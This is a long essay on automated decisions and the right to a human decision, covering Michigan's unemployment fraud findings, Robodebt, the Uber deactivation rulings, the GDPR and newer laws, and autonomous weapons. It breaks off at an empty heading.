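A finding of fraud ended a claimant's benefits at once and triggered heavy penalties, even for people who had never received any money. Most people learned of the finding only after the time to appeal had run out, and the agency didn't answer their calls. The agency took money from their wages and intercepted their tax refunds. These details come from Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeal decision that let claimants pursue their claim that the state had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described one claimant with a penalty of $29,000 and another who lost three years of federal tax refunds without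 notice.

Claimants also argued that the agency's "quintuple" fines were unconstitutionally large. According to Metro Times, a federal judge dismissed that claim, citing the damage fraud does to public programmes. That is a good reason to impose severe fines on people who commit fraud, and it also makes it more important to identify them correctly.

Michigan agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a separate case in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (Michigan Attorney General, 2024) announced that a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. About 3,000 people share the money, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), which is roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The agency itself estimated that it had wrongly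 accused about 40,000 people. Michigan Public (2023) explained that the settlement covered only people who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to give their side. Someone who only spent a year under suspicion, or lost a job offer because of it, got nothing from the settlement. The state had also promised more than $20.8 million in refunds after its own review.

### Why the same error costs poor people more

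Suppose the Australian system wrongly bills two people A$2,275 each. The first has savings, a scanner and old payslips, and spends an irritating weekend sending the payslips in. The second lives on the benefit and shares a phone. The department takes money out of each benefit payment while this person tries to reach a former employer, and the rent is two months late by the time the department admits its mistake. A refund makes up for the first person's loss fairly well, but it doesn't give the second person their home back if they have been evicted over the late rent.

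Poor people are also less likely to get the mistake corrected. Suppose an agency sent false debts to 1,000 people with savings and 1,000 without. If 80% of the people with savings got theirs cancelled but only 30% of the others did, 200 false debts would remain in the first group and 700 in the second. Poor people would be left with three and a half times as many false debts, even though the software made the same number of mistakes in each group.

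The agency may not notice this. If it counts successful challenges as its mistakes, it will record 800 mistakes about people with savings and 300 about people without, so the system will appear to work best for the people it harms most. The Royal Commission thought that some people had undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they couldn't prove they didn't owe it. Each of those payments would have appeared in the accounts as a successful recovery.

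Individual lawsuits don't solve this, because a lawyer would cost more than most of the debts. Recipients needed class actions and free legal help, and these take years. Michigan's claimants waited until 2024 to be compensated for findings that began in 2013. A person with money can wait that long, or ignore the matter until the government gives up, but someone who lives from one payment to the next may accept a false debt just to stop collectors' calls.

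### Was the policy to blame?

Nataliya Ilyushina, a research fellow at RMIT University in Melbourne, argued in the university's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that the fault lay in people's lack of judgement about what the machine could do, not in the machine itself. On this view, Australia had an unlawful policy that happened to run on a computer, and blaming automation only distracts from the officials who chose the policy.

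A good deal of evidence supports her. An average can't show what someone earned in a given fortnight, whether a computer or a clerk works it out. In 2015, department staff ran a version of the scheme by hand, but they still relied on the tax office's figure if nobody replied. In Michigan, staff took part in thousands of cases that went wrong because of averaging. People, not software, also left the legal problem out of the cabinet proposal and misled the Ombudsman. Blaming the computer can even help those responsible. When the Michigan settlement was approved, the agency's director said the lawsuit had pointed out the limitations of its computer system. But the agency had decided that the system should find fraud when a questionnaire wasn't returned.

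However, the policy doesn't explain the scale. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 cases in the first plan. The online scheme sent 20,000 letters a week. The government could promise large savings only because it expected to need very few officers, so without automation it would have had much less reason to adopt the policy.

Automation also changed which people the department pursued. If an officer has to review each file, the department has reason to choose files that probably contain a large debt, but once a letter costs almost nothing and the recipient does the checking, it can gain by writing even to people who probably owe little or nothing. The commission observed that the 20,000 files officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money, so the new letters went largely to people from whom there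 was less to recover. It could not establish how many debts were smaller than the cost of collecting them.

Finally, the scheme removed the person most likely to notice a mistake. In the worked example, an officer who opened the file would see that the benefit began in the fourteenth fortnight, and could confirm with one call to the employer that the job had ended just before. After finding this pattern in ten files in a row, the officer might tell a supervisor that the method was faulty. Without an officer, the first person who could notice was the recipient, who saw only one debt and could not tell a general fault from a misunderstanding about their own case.

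The department eventually brought in many temporary staff because the online system worked so badly, but they mainly dealt with enquiries about debts the system had already raised. An officer can protect people from a bad rule only if the job includes checking the facts and the power to stop a debt. Australia could have prevented the A$2,275 error by keeping such an officer or by programming the software to seek missing information from the employer. The debts were wrong because of the policy, and automation let the department send them cheaply to hundreds of thousands of people.

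### What automation could do for claimants

Poor people also have the most to gain from a benefit system that works quickly, since a week's delay in payment matters far more to someone without food than to someone with savings. Software can process a straightforward claim at any hour. It also removes some of an official's discretion, which can help a claimant whom the official dislikes or doesn't believe, but makes it harder for the official to grant a humane exception. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, which treats the affair as a failure of public policy, accepts that automation may bring substantial efficiency gains once governments have dealt with the legal and ethical problems.

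Automation can also give people money or services without making them ask. Moynihan gives the example of Medicaid insurance, which the state can renew automatically using information it already holds. The recipient doesn't have to fill in a form, and someone who misses a letter stays insured by default. The department in Australia could similarly have used its tax data to look for people who had received too little.

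If software wrongly renews someone's insurance, the loss is spread across millions of taxpayers, but if it wrongly raises a debt, one person bears the whole loss. An agency could reasonably let software approve payments by itself while requiring an officer to check the evidence before it takes money away. The distinction isn't perfect, because an agency that overpays people automatically may later demand the money back, turning its own mistake into their debt. Many people would also prefer a slightly smaller payment they can rely on to a larger one they may have to return.

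The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions rather than an end to them. The framework would include a clear way to have a decision reviewed, a plain explanation of how the process works, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle.

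More than three years later, the framework was still unfinished. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report on the warning, describes one of the centre's examples, a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the staff who assess them are not allowed to correct the result.

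## Dismissal by software and the legal right to a human decision

A company that manages its workers through an app can stop someone's income at once by blocking their account. Uber calls this deactivation, while some drivers' representatives call it "robo-firing". Lawsuits over the practice have forced European courts to decide how much a person must contribute to a decision for it to count as human.

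### The drivers' cases in Amsterdam

Uber sent each of four drivers a message saying that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one message described what the driver had supposedly done. With support from a British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), the drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts what machines may decide about people on their own.

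Uber answered that people had made these decisions. According to the fullest English account, *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati, software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then took the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's output. Both had to agree, according to *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the first ruling. In that ruling, the Amsterdam District Court accepted that the decisions were not fully automated. In the same month, it ordered Ola, a similar company, to explain a decision that its software had made alone. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

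In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about three of the four Uber drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *April 2023* puts it. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible.

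Two employees and a written protocol were therefore not enough without evidence of what the employees had done. An interview does not prove that a decision was fair either, because an interviewer who has already decided can listen and then confirm what the software found.

The court also decided what Uber had to tell the three drivers. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on the rulings, that a company must disclose the factors behind an automated decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court replied that secrecy might justify withholding some details but not everything.

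However, it held that companies owe this explanation only for fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the view of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated. The Dutch rule oddly left the fourth driver with no right to learn how the software had assessed him, because he had more human contact than the others.

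The other drivers won but did not immediately get their explanation. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling in two drivers' cases and owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the software. The union was involved in the dispute, but it quotes the judge as writing that Uber may have been deliberately withholding information about its business model.

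A separate complaint by 171 French drivers led to a much larger penalty in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French authority's announcement, *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

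Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and leaves out drivers suspended over suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people lost income.

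### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

All these cases involve Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or union membership.

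In many cases, Article 22 gives people a human review after an automated decision instead of a human decision. A worker who has lost a week's pay by the time someone reviews the case may find that a poor substitute. The consent exception is also hard to apply to work, because a driver who refuses the platform's terms can't drive for it.

A company can avoid Article 22 by meaningfully involving a person in the decision. European guidelines require this person to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. This still left a gap for cases where one company produces a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed that gap in December 2023.

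A bank refused a woman a loan after the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it had only supplied information while the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

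Under the ruling, what determines the result matters more than who formally makes the decision. A company could hardly avoid it by employing a clerk to send a refusal letter for every low score. But the Court did not specify how strongly a score must influence the decision, and its case involved two organisations. It is less certain that the same reasoning applies to Uber, where the fraud software and the risk team belong to one company, although the Amsterdam court reached a similar result by examining what the team had contributed.

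In February 2025 the Court of Justice also strengthened the right to an explanation of automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

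### Rules written for work

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 for people who work through apps. It was adopted in 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer any request for a review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. These rules on automated management also protect the self-employed, which matters because platforms often classify their workers that way.

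The directive requires a human to decide even on a suspension, which could be a problem in an emergency. If a passenger reports an assault at 3 am, the platform needs to block the driver quickly, so it must keep someone on duty who can do it. If a document has expired or a route looks suspiciously long, the platform can usually wait a few hours.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and reject their output. High-risk systems include many that employers use to promote, monitor or dismiss people. Other provisions require employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority, and give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. That right can apply even when a person formally made the decision, which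 answers part of Metikoš's complaint. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment.

Britain has instead loosened its rules. It kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets a company automate a significant decision without meeting one of the three exceptions, unless the decision relies on sensitive data. The company must still tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

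In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. According to Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, a reviewer should be well informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the machine. The committee also recommended an AI bill and an independent oversight body, but these proposals to the government do not change the law.

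California's Legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) at the end of August 2026, which would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the system was the main basis for the decision, a person would have to review and corroborate it, and the worker could see the data behind it, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill. Bills he signs take effect on 1 January 2027 unless they set another date, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

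Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. HR Dive reported that he shared the concern about unregulated decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. The new bill's sponsors therefore required notice only after an employer has used the system, according to Mondaq's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*. This spares employers some paperwork, but workers may learn about the system only when they need to challenge its result.

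| Rules | Before a dismissal | What the worker can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful human involvement, unless an exception applies | Under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention and a challenge |
| Platform Work Directive | A decision by a human | Written reasons, and an answer to a request for review within two weeks |
| UK Act of 2025 | No human decision, unless sensitive data are involved | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a challenge |
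| California's SB 947 | No sole reliance on software, and human corroboration if software was the main basis | Notice afterwards and access to data |

The strength of the right to a human decision depends largely on how courts interpret words like "meaningful", "solely" and "primarily". An employer who has paid for software to save managers' time has an incentive to add as little human work as the law allows.

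### Why a person might be owed a human decision

Uber's systems suspended drivers for, among other things, unnecessary detours that might inflate the fare. But a driver may have taken a longer route because the police had closed a road. The software may have no record of the closure, so asking the driver can prevent a mistake.

Hearing someone before dismissing them does more than prevent mistakes. Many people would feel wronged if a manager sacked them without letting them speak, even if nothing they said could have changed the outcome, because the manager would have treated them as a problem to remove rather than a colleague who might have an explanation. Sceptics can fairly object that a hearing with no chance of changing anything is only for show, but that is a reason to listen properly.

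Reasons are useful partly because people can't contest an accusation without knowing what it is. A driver who is told only "fraud" can't tell whether to send a map, a receipt or a character reference. Reasons also help people who accept the decision, since a driver who learns that passengers complained about sudden braking can drive more gently.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson made a more philosophical argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), which is about criminal justice. They thought that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment, because this gives them a reason to take the decision seriously. A machine can't meet this condition because it can never be put on trial. The argument works well for a jury, whose members could one day be defendants. It is weaker for a risk analyst in Kraków who will probably never drive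 for Uber, although the analyst could also be dismissed from a job.

A right to a human decision can also limit an employer's power by making dismissal slower and more expensive. If each dismissal takes a manager an hour, the company has a reason not to dismiss people over trivial matters. Economists might call this inefficient, and passengers and drivers waiting to join bear some of the burden. But saving a manager's time is not a pure gain if the manager no longer checks whether the driver did anything wrong.

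### Huq's case for a good machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejected a general right to have a human decide. He was writing mainly about state decisions, such as those on welfare and bail. He concluded that none of four possible grounds justifies such a right: that human decisions are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual, and that automation harms others.

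Huq bases much of his case on comparing machines with real officials. People are biased, tired and inconsistent, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. A judge's mind is opaque too, and nobody can rerun it on a thousand test cases to see whether it treats Black and white defendants differently. If a program is more accurate and easier to test, a person who insists on a human decision may get a worse one. Huq thought that a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality would usually serve people better than a right to a human decision.

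This is a serious challenge, and its appeal is clear to anyone who has dealt with a hostile official. But calibration describes groups. If a fraud score is perfectly calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 drivers with a score of 90% have committed fraud and 100 have not. If the company acted on the score, it would accuse those 100 honest drivers even though the software was working as it should, and only further information could show who they are. Huq could answer that a driver might submit that information to another program, which may well be enough if the evidence is a receipt or a road closure. It is less likely to help a driver who thinks the company defines fraud wrongly, since a program that applies a definition can't decide that the definition is unfair.

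Even a perfect score does not settle when to dismiss someone. Let *p* be the probability that a driver has committed fraud, *F* the company's loss if it keeps a dishonest driver and *C* its loss if it removes an honest one. The company gains by deactivating the account when

*p* · *F* > (1 − *p*) · *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *F*).

Suppose fraud costs the company €500 and replacing an honest driver costs it only €50, because others are waiting for work. The company then gains by deactivating anyone with a score above about 9%. At a score of 10%, nine out of ten drivers it removes are innocent. If the calculation also includes the €5,000 that an honest driver might lose while looking for another job, *C* rises to €5,050 and the threshold to about 91%.

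A company can use the same calibrated machine with either threshold. Huq's proposal could handle this if courts treated the driver's loss as part of due process, but then judges would have to choose thresholds, which is harder than checking a program's accuracy. A human reviewer doesn't solve the problem either if the company tells the reviewer to minimise the company's costs. In that case the driver needs a rule about how much evidence a dismissal requires, whether a person or a program applies it.

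A law could partly combine Huq's argument with the case for a human by requiring employers to prove that their software is accurate, as he wants, and also giving workers a person to appeal to. Doing both would cost more than doing either alone, and the reviewer might overturn some good decisions, as the arithmetic of review shows. But workers would ask for a review mainly when they thought the software was wrong, so mistakes would make up a much larger share of the reviewer's cases than if the reviewer checked every decision.

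### What the reviewer needs

Ben Green criticizes oversight rules for assuming abilities that reviewers often lack, and his criticism applies to all these laws. To judge a suspicious detour, a reviewer would need the route, the traffic that evening, any complaint from the passenger, and the driver's own explanation, which is the hardest of these to get from a database.

The time a fair review takes is easy to underestimate. Suppose a reviewer must clear 150 flagged accounts in an eight-hour shift, or one about every three minutes. If a fair review with a phone call takes half an hour, the same person can do only 16, and the company needs more than nine times as many reviewers. It could reduce the cost by setting the software to flag fewer people, which would also mean that fewer honest drivers are called.

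How a company introduces the software matters too. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes experiments in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported their own thinking. People who had grown used to such a system were worse at noticing its later mistakes, even obvious ones. The experiments did not involve dismissals, but they suggest that an employer should have reviewers look at the evidence before the score, and should keep checking the reviewers' performance after the first month.

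A reviewer also needs the authority to disagree without being punished for it, which UnitedHealth's employees allegedly lacked. The Platform Work Directive protects reviewers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, but informal pressure, such as remarks about their productivity, is harder to prevent.

An employer can test whether human review works by slipping in some cases whose correct answer is already known, such as a driver whom the software has flagged because of a closed road, and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is a better test than how often reviewers overturn decisions, because a rate of one in a thousand could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. Spatola likewise wants agencies to test whether people can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. A regulator could ask for the results of such tests and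 would learn more from them than from a job description.

### When the problem is bargaining power

Even excellent human review would not help drivers much with pay, because a person cannot approve each offer when an app offers journeys to thousands of drivers every minute. In 2026 WIE International, a Dutch foundation, brought a collective action claiming that the way Uber automatically sets pay and allocates journeys violates Article 22. The foundation seeks to represent people who have driven for Uber in six EU countries or Britain since December 2020.

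WIE International's summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, gives preliminary estimates by the economic consultancy Oxera. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers earned less per hour overall, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% earned less, with an average loss of £5,337. These are a claimant's figures, based on data that drivers had requested from Uber, and those who do so may be unusually dissatisfied. No court has yet accepted that the software caused the losses.

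Even a driver who receives a full explanation of why the app offered €9 for a journey still has to accept €9 or wait. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) argues that people hold formal rights against platforms but lack the leverage and the means of leaving that would make those rights effective. That seems right for a driver with a car loan and no other offer of work. The machinists who lost control of their machines' speed could at least strike together, while drivers who work alone and may never meet have to build solidarity before they can do the same.

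Collective rights address this by letting workers negotiate the rule before the software applies it. A union could bargain over the lowest fare, the rating at which the company reviews an account, or the evidence it needs before accusing a driver of fraud. A union that hears the same story from 300 drivers can also tell whether the software is at fault, which one suspended driver can't do alone. The drivers in Amsterdam needed a union just to exercise their individual rights, since few people can afford years of litigation over one account.

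Spain's 2021 law on delivery riders entitles workers' representatives to learn the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions. The Platform Work Directive lets representatives take part in regular evaluations of automated decisions, at least every two years, and bring in an expert. Larger platforms must pay for the expert, which helps small unions that could not otherwise understand the disclosures. The right to be consulted is still weaker than the arrangement at Kongsberg, where the union had its own data steward and took part in the decision.

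Collective bargaining usually depends on employment status, and drivers disagree about whether they want to be employees. The Dutch union FNV argued that Uber drivers were employees and should be covered by the taxi industry's collective agreement. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat them all as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*. Some drivers had sided with Uber because they saw themselves as independent entrepreneurs. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines allow many self-employed people in a comparable position to bargain together without breaking competition law, but they don't require platforms to negotiate.

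A union can also agree to a rule that suits most of its members but harms a few. Full-time drivers might accept a minimum number of hours that excludes a parent who drives only while the children are at school. That parent still needs an individual right to ask for an exception, and someone at the company with the power to grant it.

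## Weapons that select their own targets

No appeal can undo a mistaken killing by a weapon, though one may restore an Uber driver's account that the company blocked by mistake. Human judgement can therefore only help before the attack. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about how long before the attack that judgement can be made, and whether someone has to judge each target.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its own targets after someone has launched it or switched it on. A missile that steers itself around obstacles isn't autonomous in this sense if a person chose its target. A landmine comes closer, since nobody decides to attack when the victim sets it off, but it can't search for a target.

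Warships have carried such weapons for decades. *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?* (Davidovic, 2022) describes the US Navy's Aegis system, which dates from the 1970s and can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. The commander sets in advance how Aegis will treat each kind of threat, and could, for example, let it fire by itself at fast missiles but require approval for anything slower. In its most automatic mode, sailors are on the loop and can stop it. Israel's Harpy, an explosive drone, circles over an area its operators chose before launch and dives into any enemy radar it detects. In at least one of its settings, the operators are out of the loop. The Harpy looks for radars rather than people, but it can't tell who is near them.

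Recent examples are harder to confirm. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which the panel said could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that any drone had selected a person by itself, and the maker said an operator had to order each attack. Weapons with some autonomy have since raised similar concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A witness to a strike usually can't tell whether a person chose the target, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without an operator choosing it.

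### Machines without fear or anger

Two rules in the laws of war matter most for these weapons. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines could follow these rules better than soldiers because machines feel neither fear nor anger. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the law and the commander's orders and block any that broke either.

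A frightened soldier who sees a figure with a rifle may shoot at once, since waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, even if that means being shot first, because its loss costs only money. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey from Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. He also mentioned the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system showed the plane climbing, but crew members who expected an attack reported that it was descending towards them.

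The Vincennes case shows how badly people can judge under stress. It is weaker evidence for taking them out of the decision, because the ship's Aegis system could show the plane's altitude but not what kind of plane it was. Similarly, Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, thinks machines may reliably tell a person from an object, but he finds it hard to see how they could ever tell a combatant from a civilian.

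Even a very accurate machine could kill many civilians. Suppose it recognises 99% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters. In a town with 100 fighters and 10,000 civilians, it would target 99 fighters and 100 civilians. Soldiers with the same error rates would do as badly if they shot everyone they suspected, but a patrol rarely inspects a whole town, and software connected to enough cameras could. A machine would not kill out of anger, but it would also feel no pity that could make it refuse an unlawful order, and whoever gave the order might be able to change any rule that forbade it.

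Arkin's claim is about what machines could do, and showing that a particular weapon does it would take evidence. Insurers could compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers on the same streets. A similar study of weapons would need reliable counts of wrongful deaths caused by soldiers and by machines, which are much harder to get in a war. The enemy would also try to fool the machine, a problem that self-driving taxis seldom have with pedestrians.

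### The attacker's own soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. He concluded that the military has a duty to use a remotely piloted drone instead of a crewed plane if the drone can do the job without a significant loss of capability.

Strawser did not think the same reasoning required replacing the drone's pilot too. He thought the principled objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override his principle. A pilot in a Nevada bunker is also in little danger already, so replacing the pilot would add little safety. The gain could be larger where an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, since the alternative to an autonomous drone may then be to send a soldier.

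In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen tried to extend the argument. He thinks the state should protect its soldiers from psychological and moral harm as well as death, because people who kill for their country can suffer depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt. He argues that if an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled one, the state should use it to spare soldiers this harm.

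Riesen also thinks spreading blame is better than concentrating it. He imagines a planned strike on three terrorists that would also kill three civilians. Either one commander or a panel of eleven could decide, and both are equally likely to be right. He prefers the panel because a large burden of guilt harms one person more than a small share harms each of eleven. He says autonomous weapons would similarly move blame from young soldiers to the companies and governments behind the weapons.

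But the prospect of guilt also makes people careful. Riesen answers that a machine won't become careless when others share the blame. That is true, but the engineers who test it and the officers who deploy it might. Strawser's principle covers only one side's soldiers. If an army replaces its troops with machines that are worse at recognising civilians, it makes its soldiers safer by putting civilians at greater risk.

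### Who answers for a wrongful death

Robert Sparrow set out the responsibility gap in 2007, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. If a pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow asked who could justly be held responsible when a machine did it.

The programmers may have warned that the aircraft would sometimes attack the wrong target. If it learns from experience, they can't control what it does after they hand it over. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft but neither ordered nor foresaw this attack, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its choices depend on the commander's orders. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow held that killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly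 be held responsible for it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The best reply is that commanders can be held responsible for the decision to deploy. Leveringhaus points out that they may not know what the weapon will do at a given moment, but they know that it is likely to behave in unforeseen ways, and they impose that risk on everyone in the area. Suppose tests suggest that one launch in 1,000 will hit a wrong target, and an army makes 5,000 launches. Nobody can predict which launches will go wrong, but the commanders have chosen a policy under which about five probably will. If that risk was unreasonable, they are to blame for imposing it.

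If the risk was reasonable, part of the responsibility gap remains. The generals can explain why they used the weapon, but nobody has committed the crime that a pilot would have committed by bombing the same soldiers. Leveringhaus adds that states can take responsibility where individuals can't. The United States, for example, compensated the families of Afghan civilians whom a sergeant had murdered after leaving his base without permission. A state can acknowledge a wrong by paying compensation, but the sergeant also faced charges, which a machine would not.

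Leveringhaus also questions whether lawful killing requires a responsible killer. On one view, it matters more whether the target is liable to be attacked, for example because he is responsible for an unjust threat. That view may justify killing an attacker, but it doesn't justify killing Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, who had stopped being a threat.

Holding commanders responsible can also misplace blame. A junior officer who relied on a false reliability figure could become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, so an investigation should also look at the people who tested and bought the weapon.

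### Delegation and dignity

Peter Asaro, who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Sparrow and two others, raises an objection that would hold even if someone always accepted the blame. He argues that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to use lethal force to an automated process, and that a person has a duty to make a considered and informed decision every time lives are at stake. He bases this on the human right to life and would apply it to police and prison guards as well as armies. He also thinks that someone who approves a stream of targets without the time or information to think about them may be no better than an automaton, so human involvement alone isn't enough.

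Riesen would answer that the machine has no authority and only extends human decisions. People can decide in advance what counts as surrender and how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and the weapon then applies those judgements. Artillery crews also fire at an area without considering each person in it. The disagreement is about whether a general instruction, such as "attack anyone in this valley who carries a rocket launcher", counts as a decision about a particular man who picks one up an hour later. The instruction may be close enough to such a decision if he is carrying the launcher towards a friendly base, but it clearly isn't if he is carrying it to the enemy to surrender.

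A related argument appeals to dignity. Critics say that a machine treats its victim as an object because it can't understand that it is ending a life. Leveringhaus doubts that this distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons. Programming a machine to kill civilians violates their dignity, but so does bombing them from a plane. Combatants have no right not to be attacked during battle. A missile crew may be a hundred miles away and never find out who died, so firing the missile may show combatants no more respect than using an autonomous weapon does.

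However, a person can change their mind about killing. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described an enemy soldier who ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but chose not to. Leveringhaus has argued that autonomous weapons take away the chance to revise a decision to kill, although he doesn't think this makes them morally repugnant. The loss would be greatest if machines replaced soldiers who can see their targets, and small if they replaced a distant missile crew who can't.

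### Easier wars and faster ones

One objection to these weapons is that governments may find it easier to start a war if few of their own soldiers will die in it. Riesen replies that this objection applies to any technology that protects soldiers, including drones, and that only evidence can show to what extent such protection encourages war. This is a good reply, since few people would deny soldiers armour to make politicians more cautious.

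If two hostile fleets let software respond to each other's movements within seconds, a false alarm could start a battle before any officer knew about it. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, calls this a "flash war", by analogy with sudden crashes in automated stock trading. Nobody can suspend a battle for both sides the way an exchange can suspend trading. Restricting automatic fire to incoming missiles would reduce the danger, because a mistake would then usually waste an interceptor instead of sinking a ship.

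### Tracking and tracing

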